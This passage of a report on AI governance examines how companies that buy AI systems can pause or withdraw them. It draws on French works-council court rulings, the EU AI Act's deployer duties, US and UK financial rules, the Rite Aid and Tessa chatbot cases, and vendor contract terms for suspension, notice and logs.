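People in companies that buy AI systems have little ready-made help. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined more than 220 practical tools for responsible AI, such as questionnaires and testing methods. Most were for designers and developers, and few were for organisational leaders, deployers or end users. Only 36.3% came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether the tools were usable or effective.

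### Employee representatives and the French courts

In France, employee representatives have halted AI rollouts even though they cannot switch the systems off or order a halt themselves. French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council before introducing new technology. The council's opinion is only advisory, but an employer that skips the consultation breaks the law. The Cour de cassation (2024), France's highest court for labour disputes, confirmed that a judge may order the missing consultation and suspend the measure until it takes place.

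On 14 February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's AI applications until consultation with its works council ended. *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, by the law firm CMS, describes the dispute. The company told the council in January 2024 that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The council repeatedly asked for a consultation and sued in June. The company opened one in September but let employees use the applications before the council had given its opinion. It argued that this was only a pilot, but the judge considered it a first implementation. CMS describes the case as the first of its kind to involve AI.

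Several later rulings have reached the same result. In July 2025 a court in Créteil suspended the use of generative AI tools at a press group, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal suspended AI tools at a specialist media company. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) reports that the company had set rules for using ChatGPT and had given its journalists an in-house editorial assistant. The court held that a technology can be new to a company even if it is common elsewhere, and that the employer still had to consult the workers' council even though some employees were already using AI on their own.

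The case closest to an ordinary purchase concerned CS Group, an information systems company with 2,241 employees. It wanted to replace Whoz, a program that two of its business units used to record skills and generate CVs, with two bought products, Napta and Cornerstone Skills. The judge accepted in the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) that Whoz already used AI and that the new products' functions did not go substantially further. But the judge still found that a consultation was required, because the new products would cover all employees and managers would use the data in annual appraisals and to assign people to projects.

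The judge ordered CS Group to open a consultation and to suspend the rollout in the meantime. Disobeying either order would cost the company €500 a day for up to 90 days, starting a month after formal notice. The maximum for both orders was €90,000, which a company of that size might be willing to pay. CS Group had already paused the rollout while it waited for the decision.

The company's evidence in that case shows how much a buyer depends on its vendors. CS Group submitted an email from Napta, listing the functions of both products, to prove what the new software would do. The judge gave the email limited weight as evidence about Cornerstone Skills because it came only from Napta.

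Not every trial of AI requires a company to consult its works council. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* explains that on 10 February 2026 a Paris court ruled that a four-month, voluntary trial of Microsoft's Copilot did not require consultation. The company had not yet decided to deploy the tool permanently, and the judge found that it had very little effect on working conditions. In these cases, the duty to consult therefore depends mainly on whether the tool is really in use and what it changes for the staff. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* notes that, under the CS Group order, a technology need not be new to require a consultation, so a French company that withdraws one AI product may have to consult its works council before it can use the replacement.

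At Infopro Digital, the press group in the Créteil case, employee representatives delayed the company's plans twice but did not gain the power to reject them. After the order, management opened consultations, and the works councils of two of its companies gave negative opinions, according to *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), by the journalists' union SNJ-CGT. The opinions did not bind the company. SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company announced it would abolish all 19 permanent sub-editor posts and create five new editing posts that involved working with AI. Paquette's *LSA, l'Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l'IA* (2026) reports that by September that plan was suspended too.

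Unions still use the argument. On 30 September 2026, the union CFE-CGC filed a formal complaint at RATP, the Paris transport operator, alleging that management had not consulted staff representatives about AI, according to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026).

This route is usually too slow and too narrow to stop a faulty system already in use. The first Nanterre case took eight months from lawsuit to order, and the CS Group case took about ten weeks. The courts asked whether the employer had consulted its staff and how the software affected them, so wrong messages to the lender's customers would matter only indirectly.

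French law also requires employers to inform the works council before they change automated systems for managing staff. An employer can't inform the council in time if a vendor changes the model without telling the employer.

### The offices compared

Companies divide these powers differently, and one person may hold several of the posts. The table shows a common arrangement in a company that has bought a finished product.

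| Office | Formal power | Switch it can reach | What it gets to know | What it gains or loses by a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Stops the department's own use | Staff access, the vendor's settings | Outputs, complaints, the cost of delay | Misses targets, but avoids further complaints |
| IT operations | Acts on request, or by itself in a breakdown | Accounts, connections, data feeds | Traffic, failed requests, outages | Downtime may count against it |
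| Security | Isolates systems during an attack or leak | Accounts, network access | Alerts, unusual access | Loses little and may prevent a breach |
| Risk and model validation | Grants, limits or withdraws approval | None | Test results, the vendor's documents | Loses little, but may anger departments |
| Legal and compliance | Advises, and sometimes signs off a launch | None | Legal duties, complaints, regulators' letters | Less exposure from errors, possible breach of other promises |
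| Data protection officer | Advises, monitors and reports to top management | None | The company's uses of personal data | The law forbids penalties for doing the job |
| Chief data or AI officer | Whatever the chief executive delegates | Data feeds, if they are in the officer's charge | Which systems and data are in use | Adoption targets may suffer |
| Procurement | Refuses, renews or ends a purchase | No technical switch, only contract rights | Contract terms, some vendor notices | The company may pay for an idle product |
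| AI committee | Usually recommends | None | What other offices report | Members' departments may lose a tool |
| Chief executive and board | Can order any halt inside the company | Other people's, by giving an order | Summaries, often late | Lost revenue or savings, less liability |
| Front-line staff | Correct or hold back single outputs | Their own use of the system | Individual errors, customers' reactions | More manual work, possible friction with managers |
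| Employee representatives | Must be consulted on some rollouts; in France, can ask a court to suspend one | None | What the employer discloses, experts' reports | Gain time to negotiate, may delay a useful tool |

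## What the law requires of a company that uses someone else's AI

Few laws specify which of these offices may stop a bought AI system. The European Union's AI Act comes close. It will require some companies to suspend a system when they have reason to think it is dangerous, but it lets those companies choose who gives the order.

### Which systems and buyers the AI Act covers

The Act's main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or assessing creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they are safety components in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary, points out that a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

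The lender's assistant probably falls outside these rules, since writing to customers about missed payments isn't on the list. It would come closer to being covered if the lender let it judge which customers could afford a repayment plan. To see how the duties work, suppose the lender also buys a product that would be high-risk because it scores loan applicants.

The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market its provider. For the loan scorer, this is the vendor. But according to Data Protection Report, a buyer can also become a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or builds an agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs. A personnel department that sets up a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants could therefore take on a provider's much heavier duties without realising it.

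A company that becomes a provider also gains some rights. Under the Act's amended Article 25, the original provider must give it technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Article 25 gives an ordinary deployer no such right to test access, although the deployer may need the same information to decide whether to halt the system.

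### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties is binding yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were not ready in time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems, appeared only in October 2026.

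Many systems will be exempt from the duties even after those dates. A product that reaches the EU market before the rules apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the vendor first sold that type and model, not on when a particular customer bought it. If the vendor launches the loan scorer in November 2027, a lender that buys it in 2029 will also be exempt, provided the design hasn't changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

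This exemption creates a problem for a company that cannot see changes to the model. The amending regulation does not specify whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change of design. If so, a model change could bring a deployer under the Act without its knowledge.

Since February 2025, every deployer has also had a milder duty to attend to its staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty, so companies must now take measures to support that literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

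### People with authority and a way to stop

The amendments did not change the deployer's own duties. Under Article 26(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The next paragraph leaves the company free to organise its own resources. The Act does not specify which position these people must hold, so the lender could appoint a credit manager, a model validator or a team of clerks. It should be wary of appointing its data protection officer, whose independence the GDPR protects.

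If developers of the most capable models follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, they must allocate four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Article 26 has no comparable scheme for deployers.

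Article 26 also does not define what the overseers need authority to do. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which sets design requirements for vendors, gives the best indication. The vendor must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the overseers watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and avoid trusting it automatically. The overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output. Under Article 14(4)(e), they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

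Under Article 14, the people who correct a system's outputs should also be able to interrupt it. An overseer who needs a director's permission to press the stop button hardly has the authority to use it. A company could read these provisions more narrowly, because the duty to suspend a system falls on the deployer as an organisation. Overseers might then correct individual scores while a director decides whether to suspend the scoring system. It is safer to let at least one overseer order a pause and leave decisions about longer suspensions to somebody more senior.

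Article 14 allows a vendor to build oversight measures into the product or to identify measures for the deployer to carry out, so the stop function may not be a button. The vendor of the loan scorer might instead tell the lender to disconnect its own data feed. The Act also qualifies these abilities with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much a vendor has to supply is open to argument.

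Perez criticises the stop-button rule for leaving open hard questions such as who may stop a system, when, and who is accountable if nobody acts. The rule does not define a safe state either. For the loan scorer, a safe state would presumably mean sending unfinished applications to a human reviewer instead of rejecting them automatically.

### When a deployer must suspend a system

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of the vendor's instructions for use. If the deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed could create a risk, it must suspend use. It must also inform, without undue delay, the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the product rules.

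The definition of risk in the European Commission's *Article 79* comes from general product law, which Eurlexa (2024) reproduces. A product presents a risk if it could do more harm than people consider reasonable and acceptable for its purpose and foreseeable use. For AI systems, only harm to health, safety or fundamental rights counts. A few mistaken loan refusals would probably not meet that test, but discrimination might.

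Suppose the scorer normally rejects 20% of applicants, whether or not they were born abroad. One week, 100 people born abroad apply, with finances much like everybody else's. The lender would expect about 20 rejections. Chance could easily produce 25, but hardly ever 45. If the lender sees 45 while other applicants' results stay the same, it has reason to suspect discrimination, even without knowing what changed inside the model.

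Article 26 does not require the deployer to find the cause of a problem before it acts. This makes the duty workable for a company with black-box access, which sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Outputs, complaints or a warning from the vendor can be reason enough to act.

The deployer's threshold also looks lower than the regulator's. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority evaluates a system when it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk. A deployer needs only "reason" to consider that use "may" lead to a risk. On this reading, the lender should suspend the scorer on weaker evidence than the authority would need to open an evaluation. But the difference in wording may be accidental, and a court might give it little weight.

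It is harder to say how actively a deployer must look for trouble. The deployer bases its monitoring on instructions that the vendor writes. If the vendor tells the lender to check only that the scorer is running, the lender could claim to have complied while missing the rejections. The vendor may not know what else to recommend if it lacks information about the underlying model, as did the maker of the hiring tool that Punzi and colleagues examined.

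But thin instructions would probably be a poor excuse for a lender that already had the evidence. The duty applies when a company has reason to consider that there is a risk, even if its managers have not reached that conclusion. If rejected applicants had been complaining for a month, a regulator could argue that the lender had reason to consider the risk, even if no overseer had read the complaints. The duty therefore gives companies an incentive to get complaints to the people who can halt the system.

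When the duty applies, restricting the scorer may not satisfy it. Article 26 requires the lender to suspend use, even if it might prefer to keep the scorer running and have an employee approve every result. The article doesn't specify how long the suspension should last or what evidence would justify ending it. If the authority evaluates the scorer and finds that it breaks the rules, it can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the scorer within 15 working days at most, but the lender can act much sooner.

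After a "serious incident", such as a death or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, the deployer must immediately inform the vendor first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the vendor, it has to follow the reporting rules that normally apply to the vendor.

The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only if it controls them. If the scorer runs on the vendor's computers, the lender may have to ask the vendor for the logs that would show when the rejections began to rise.

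If EU financial law already regulates the internal governance of a deployer, such as a bank, complying with those rules counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty. This concession mentions only monitoring, so the deployer should assume that it still has to report risks and suspend the system.

A company that reports a risk may have a different supervisor from its vendor. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office will generally supervise systems whose provider, or another company in its group, developed the underlying model. Customers outside that group stay under national supervision. A national authority could therefore receive the lender's report about a vendor that the AI Office supervises.

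The amendments require the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also promises later guidelines on deployers' obligations. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### American guidance for banks

American bank regulators also expect a buyer to oversee models it cannot inspect, but they have made that expectation unenforceable. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued guidance known as SR 26-2. It replaces guidance from 2011 and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

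The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* applies its principles to vendors' models, even when a vendor withholds its code, data or methods. A bank should try to understand the model's design and performance, validate it or have outsiders validate it, and keep monitoring it. One method the guidance recommends is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. A bank can do this without knowing how a vendor calculates credit scores, by checking whether borrowers with good scores repaid their loans.

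The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective. They need enough standing and influence in the company to bring about changes. This goes further than the advisory role many companies give their validators, but the guidance does not explicitly give the experts a right to stop a model.

For a model whose performance gets worse, it suggests adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model, or applying an overlay, which is a correction to the model's output. It doesn't list stopping the model as a response. A bank that buys a finished product can usually apply only the overlay on its own and has to ask the vendor for the rest. If the vendor refuses or takes too long, the bank needs to be able to stop using the model, so its challengers should have a say in that decision too.

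A bank that ignores SR 26-2 will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A validator can therefore use the guidance as a good argument inside the bank but cannot enforce it as a rule.

The guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text or images, on the ground that both are new and changing rapidly. At an American bank, it could therefore cover a conventional statistical model that scores loan applications but not the assistant, even though the assistant's language model may be harder to understand.

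For the excluded systems, the regulators refer banks to their own risk management and governance practices, so a bank must decide for itself who may halt the assistant, how to test it and what would justify a pause. General law still applies, so if the assistant misstates a customer's debt, the bank can't defend itself by pointing out that SR 26-2 doesn't cover language models.

### Rules that name a person or require a stop

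Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named people at banks, insurers and other financial firms answerable for particular parts of the business. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Because managers are responsible for areas of the business, they remain responsible when those areas use a system bought from a vendor.

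In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over the bank's troubled move to a new computer platform in 2018. TSB had outsourced much of the work, and the regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. Although the case involved ordinary software, a manager responsible for a bought AI system could face similar action for accepting a vendor's assurances too readily.

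Personal liability gives a manager a strong reason to insist on a working off switch. It may also encourage them to collect documents that would look good in an investigation. The regime doesn't specify when a system has to stop.

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, including systems that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to introduce minimum practices such as testing before use, ongoing monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had to stop using high-impact systems that did not meet these requirements, unless their chief AI officer granted a written waiver.

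This kind of rule suits a buyer that can't inspect the model, because an agency only has to prove that a required test is missing, not that the system is harming anybody. But a system can pass every required test and still fail later, and a chief AI officer who is also expected to promote AI may grant waivers freely. The memorandum binds federal agencies, not private companies, although a company could adopt the same rule for its purchases.

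| Regime | Who must follow it | Who has to be able to act | When use must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers chosen by the deployer | When the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk |
| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | Mainly large banks, but it is not enforceable | Independent experts with the standing to effect change | No set point |
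| UK Senior Managers Regime | Financial firms and their senior managers | The manager responsible for that part of the business | No set point |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | The agency, though its chief AI officer can grant waivers | When a high-impact system lacks a required practice and has no waiver |

### How rarely the rules require a stop

The AI Act is unusual in requiring deployers to suspend a system. Perez reviewed forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven have binding requirements to stop a system, but none of the forty fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may run again. His count of rules doesn't show how many companies they cover or how often anyone enforces them.

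The United States has no federal law of this kind, although members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Perez, state AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures but don't give anyone the power to interrupt a system. When the government wanted to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls. A company whose product depended on those models would have found little in American AI law about who could order such a halt or when service should resume.

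Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it. He would also create emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on, and give supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need. The first proposal would matter most to a buyer, because it could require the vendor and the model developer to maintain their own means of stopping the agent.

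People may not use their right to stop something, even when that right is clear. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone present was allowed to press the marked stop button. People passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. An employee who suspects that an AI system is misbehaving usually has less obvious evidence and more to lose by being wrong.

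### Rite Aid and the vendor's face recognition

Even without a law on halting AI, a regulator can penalise a company that fails to oversee an AI system it bought. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used face recognition from outside vendors in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The software compared customers' faces with images of people Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing, and alerted employees to matches.

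The FTC alleged that many of the matches were wrong. Employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police, sometimes in front of friends or relatives. False matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, according to the complaint.

Most of the failures the FTC described were within the buyer's control, and Rite Aid could have discovered them without seeing the model's code. Rite Aid allegedly did not test the software's accuracy before using it or ask whether the vendor had. It also used poor-quality images, trained employees inadequately and didn't track how often the alerts were false. In some cases, the software flagged the same person at dozens of shops across the country, which should have made anyone who compared the alerts suspicious.

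Rite Aid settled the case, so no court tested the allegations. The company said it fundamentally disagreed with them and had tried the technology in only a limited number of shops. It had stopped using the technology before the FTC's investigation began.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. If it used another automated system to identify customers from their faces, voices or other biometric data, it had to assess the risks and stop using the system if it could not control them. The FTC imposed this duty to halt on Rite Aid, but American law had not imposed it on buyers in general. The settlement came more than three years after Rite Aid had turned off face recognition on its cameras, so it did not protect the customers whom employees had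 wrongly accused.

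## Writing the power to halt into the vendor contract

When the lender's head of collections orders a pause, her colleagues have to obey, but the vendor has to stop only if the contract requires it. Without that requirement, messages could keep going out until the day's list is finished, even if IT cuts the data feed, because the vendor runs the assistant and may already hold the names and balances.

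She would also have to find out which customers received a wrong balance. If the vendor holds the logs, it can be slow to hand them over or charge for them. The lender may also owe the same fee whether or not it uses the assistant. Duffus and May note that older software contracts typically don't give the buyer the power to take a system offline.

### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered visitors to its website a chatbot called Tessa, which took them through a programme on body image. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and her colleagues had designed Tessa to choose from answers experts had written in advance, and had tested that version in a trial with about 700 women. A company called Cass ran the software.

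In 2022 Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could give answers that no expert had written. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told NPR in June 2023 that this was part of a system upgrade and complied with the contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, told NPR that nobody had informed the charity of the change, which it would not have approved.

NEDA had received at least one warning. In late 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation, sent it screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks. That wording soon disappeared. Rauws attributed the wording to scripted text, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA had reported an AI-written answer and Cass had corrected it. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

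On 29 May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had once had an eating disorder, posted on Instagram that Tessa had given her advice on losing weight, including how many calories to cut. A NEDA official publicly called this a lie, then deleted the comment after seeing screenshots. The psychologist Alexis Conason tried the chatbot and got similar advice. On 30 May NEDA announced it had taken Tessa down. It was closing its staffed helpline at about the same time, so it had little to offer in Tessa's place.

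NEDA could evidently get Tessa stopped within a day once it believed the evidence, but by its own account it never had the chance to refuse the change. Since the contract isn't public, outsiders can't tell whether Cass broke it. If the contract had required NEDA's consent to a generative feature, Cass would have had to ask for it in 2022. A shared record of bad answers would also have made Thompson more likely to know about the earlier incident.

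### Stopping on request

The most useful clause for the head of collections requires the vendor to suspend the assistant within a stated time of her request. Vendors often prefer to promise "reasonable efforts", to accept requests only in office hours, or to act only once they have confirmed a fault. Any of these terms can prevent a prompt suspension. At 50 wrong messages an hour, the rate after the silent change, the assistant would send another 12 or 13 before a 15-minute deadline, but could send 500 if the vendor had until the next working day.

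Public buyers in the EU can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that doesn't represent the Commission's official position. The clauses require the supplier to provide a stop button or similar procedure, in wording close to Article 14 of the AI Act. A button the buyer can press is better than a supplier's promise to stop the system on request. If the supplier has reason to think the system doesn't conform to the clauses, it must correct the system immediately. But the clauses set no deadline for a stop that needs the supplier's help, and they don't specify what the buyer pays in the meantime.

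The EU model clauses are only a schedule to a larger contract, which has to settle such questions. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells complains that the official commentary gives buyers little help in fitting the clauses into that contract.

### Paying during a pause

A right to suspend an AI system is worth less if the customer must keep paying while the system is off. Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026), the standard contract of a large business-software vendor, bases fees on the subscriptions a customer bought and "not actual usage". Unless the order form provides otherwise, the customer can't cancel its payments or reduce the number of subscriptions during the term.

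The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard services agreement makes any minimum spending commitment non-cancellable. If the contract ends early, the unpaid remainder is due immediately unless the customer ended it for cause. If the lender committed €240,000 over two years on these terms, paid €60,000 in the first six months and then withdrew the system as a precaution, it would owe the remaining €180,000 at once. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, indicates that minimum commitments were still non-cancellable in the January 2026 version.

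Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the customer end the contract at any time by giving notice. A customer that pays only for what it uses can also pause at no charge by not sending requests.

Vendors can fairly object to suspension without penalty, because they give discounts in return for predictable income and a customer could declare a pause just to save money in a quiet month. A reasonable compromise is for the lender to pay for the first day or two of any pause, but nothing at all if the vendor or its suppliers are at fault. The lender has an even stronger case against a penalty when the product is high-risk, because the AI Act will sometimes require it to suspend use.

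### When the supplier cuts off the customer

Suppliers reserve much broader powers to halt the service than they give their customers.

| Supplier | When it may suspend a customer's access | What it promises the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk to its services, a breach of its rules, a legal ban, a material rise in its costs, or a cut-off by one of its own suppliers | Reasonable efforts to give notice and restore access, but no liability for the consequences |
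| OpenAI | A legal requirement, a breach of the agreement or its policies, or a security emergency | Reasonable efforts to give notice, limit the suspension and restore access |
| Salesforce | A breach of its usage rules that it judges to threaten its services | Commercially reasonable efforts to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first |

Some of these powers protect other customers, for instance during an attack. A supplier also has to obey the law, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models in June 2026. But the customer can do little about a rise in Anthropic's costs or a dispute between Anthropic and its cloud provider, and either could take the lender's assistant offline.

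The lender would recover little of what such a halt cost it. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Both exclude lost profits, and Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute. If a customer pays €10,000 a month and something goes wrong after two months, the limit is €20,000. A lender that bought a finished product normally has no contract with the model developer, so it has to claim against the vendor. The vendor will want a similar limit because it can't recover more from the developer.

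### Notice of model changes

The developers' published notice periods mostly cover the retirement of models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which appear to be generally available models, would shut down on 14 January 2027. A customer objected on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

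A supplier can also change its policy. Anthropic's retirement page used to include a promise of at least six months' notice, and customers got six months for the retirements announced in January 2025. Anthropic now promises 60 days, and it gave exactly that for Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026. A buyer that needs longer should put the number of days in the contract instead of relying on a web page.

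Users of finished products may get less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep them available to customers' own software. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April, but only inside the custom assistants they had built.

Changes that leave a system running are harder to cover in a contract. In its services agreement, OpenAI promises notice if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, which is hardly enough time to test the new version. A change that makes the lender's assistant more fluent but worse at copying balances might not count as a reduction.

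The EU clauses require new documentation after a "substantial modification", but a change the supplier planned for in its original assessment generally doesn't qualify. So a supplier could list regular model updates in advance and argue that none of them is substantial. The lender would do better to require notice of specific changes, such as a different model, model version, set of instructions or safety filter, so that it doesn't have to argue about whether a change mattered.

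### Staying on a fixed version

Notice is more useful if the buyer can also delay the change. If the lender can stay on a fixed version, it can test the new one on its own messages before switching, and go back if the error rate rises.

This option ends when the developer retires the model, unless somebody pays to keep the model running. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for this, but a small lender is unlikely to do so. The vendor may also want an exception for urgent security fixes, which is reasonable if it has to report each fix the same day. Unannounced changes are still possible, so the lender still has to monitor the outputs.

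### Incidents, complaints and logs

Duffus and May recommend that the contract require the vendor to tell the buyer promptly about any incident and, separately, to pass on complaints that point to a problem with the AI. The second duty matters a great deal in debt collection, because a customer who gets a wrong balance may reply to the message, and the reply goes to the vendor. In American Banker, Duffus asks whether a bank's collections agency has to report such complaints or tell the bank that it has changed the message. She adds that some vendor contracts need a complete rewrite.

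Vendors tend to limit incident clauses to "confirmed" or "material" incidents, or to security breaches. A wrong balance does not count as any of these until somebody has investigated it. The lender could instead ask for a weekly list of all complaints about wrong information and an immediate call if more than, say, ten arrive in a day.

Access to logs lets the lender find the customers it has misinformed. The lender needs the text, time and recipient of each message, and the model version that wrote it. Under the EU clauses, the supplier must keep the logs it controls for the length of the contract and hand them over at the end, but real-time access is optional. A buyer that overlooks this option might have to wait for the supplier to provide the logs while deciding whether to halt the system. Short storage periods and fees for each export also hinder access.

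### The right to test

A buyer that can't inspect a model has to test it from outside, and some contracts restrict even that. Salesforce bars access to its services "for purposes of monitoring their availability, performance or functionality". The restriction appears next to a ban on competitors and may be aimed at them. A company that reads the messages it sends to its own customers is just using the product. But if the lender ran 50 invented cases through the assistant every morning to check the balances, it would come close to what the restriction forbids, so it should get written permission for such tests.

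OpenAI's standard agreement offers copies of independent audit reports once a year, and these cover security rather than the accuracy of the answers. The EU clauses go much further. They allow an audit once a year and after any substantial modification, and the supplier must let auditors interview its staff and visit its premises. The buyer pays for the audit, but owes the supplier no fee for cooperating if the auditors find a failure. An annual audit can reveal poor working practices, but it won't catch an unannounced change on the day it happens.

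The lender also needs something to compare test results with. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, publishes a template vendor agreement and a fact sheet for vendors to describe their systems. If the lender attached a completed fact sheet to its contract, it could hold the vendor to the accuracy stated there.

### Help with leaving, and the EU's rules for banks

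To withdraw a system for good, the lender has to export its data and move the work elsewhere. Salesforce lets customers export their data if they ask within 30 days of the contract's end, and after that it has no duty to keep the data. OpenAI's agreement provides for deletion within 30 days. The lender would want its message templates, customer replies and logs before then, in a format that other software can read.

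The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and many other financial firms, though some non-bank lenders fall outside it. A covered firm's contracts for digital services must state how either side can end them and how the firm gets its data back. The firm must be able to end a contract if the provider seriously breaches it or the law, if monitoring reveals something that could alter the service, or if the provider proves weak at managing its own risks.

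The rules are stricter for services that support a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances or its ability to operate. The firm then needs a documented and tested exit plan and the right to inspect and audit the provider. The contract must also require the provider to keep the service running for a transition period while the firm moves away. A bank could argue either way about whether an assistant that writes to late payers supports such a function.

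DORA mainly addresses the risk that a service disappears, so it is a strong basis for a withdrawal but only a partial one for a pause. A right to end a contract doesn't oblige the vendor to stop sending messages immediately. The transition period might even be unwelcome, because a bank that leaves over an assistant that misstates debts wants the records and some help with moving, not another three months of the assistant. The bank needs to write a separate right to pause into the contract.

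### The same duties for the vendor's suppliers

If the developer gives a vendor 60 days' notice before retiring a model, the vendor would be rash to promise the lender six months. Intermediaries can shorten the time further. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the last day for Claude Opus 4 on the company's data platform, more than six weeks before Anthropic's own retirement date of 15 June.

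The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, in which the vendor promises to obtain the same duties from its suppliers. A small vendor renting a model on standard terms may be unable to keep that promise. The lender can still ask the vendor to name the model developer and the hosting company, forward their notices within two working days, seek the lender's consent before replacing either, and answer for their failures as if they were its own. The EU clauses help with the first request, because the technical documentation must describe any third-party pre-trained systems and their licence terms.

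Vendors often weaken the last promise by excluding "third-party services" from their liability. In a product built on another company's model, that exclusion could cover the part most likely to fail.

### A suspension clause for the lender

In plain words, the lender's clause could read as follows:

1. The lender may tell the vendor to pause the assistant at any time, by phone or email, without giving a reason. The head of collections, her deputy and the IT duty manager may each do this.
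2. The vendor will stop all messages within 15 minutes, day or night, including messages already waiting to go out.
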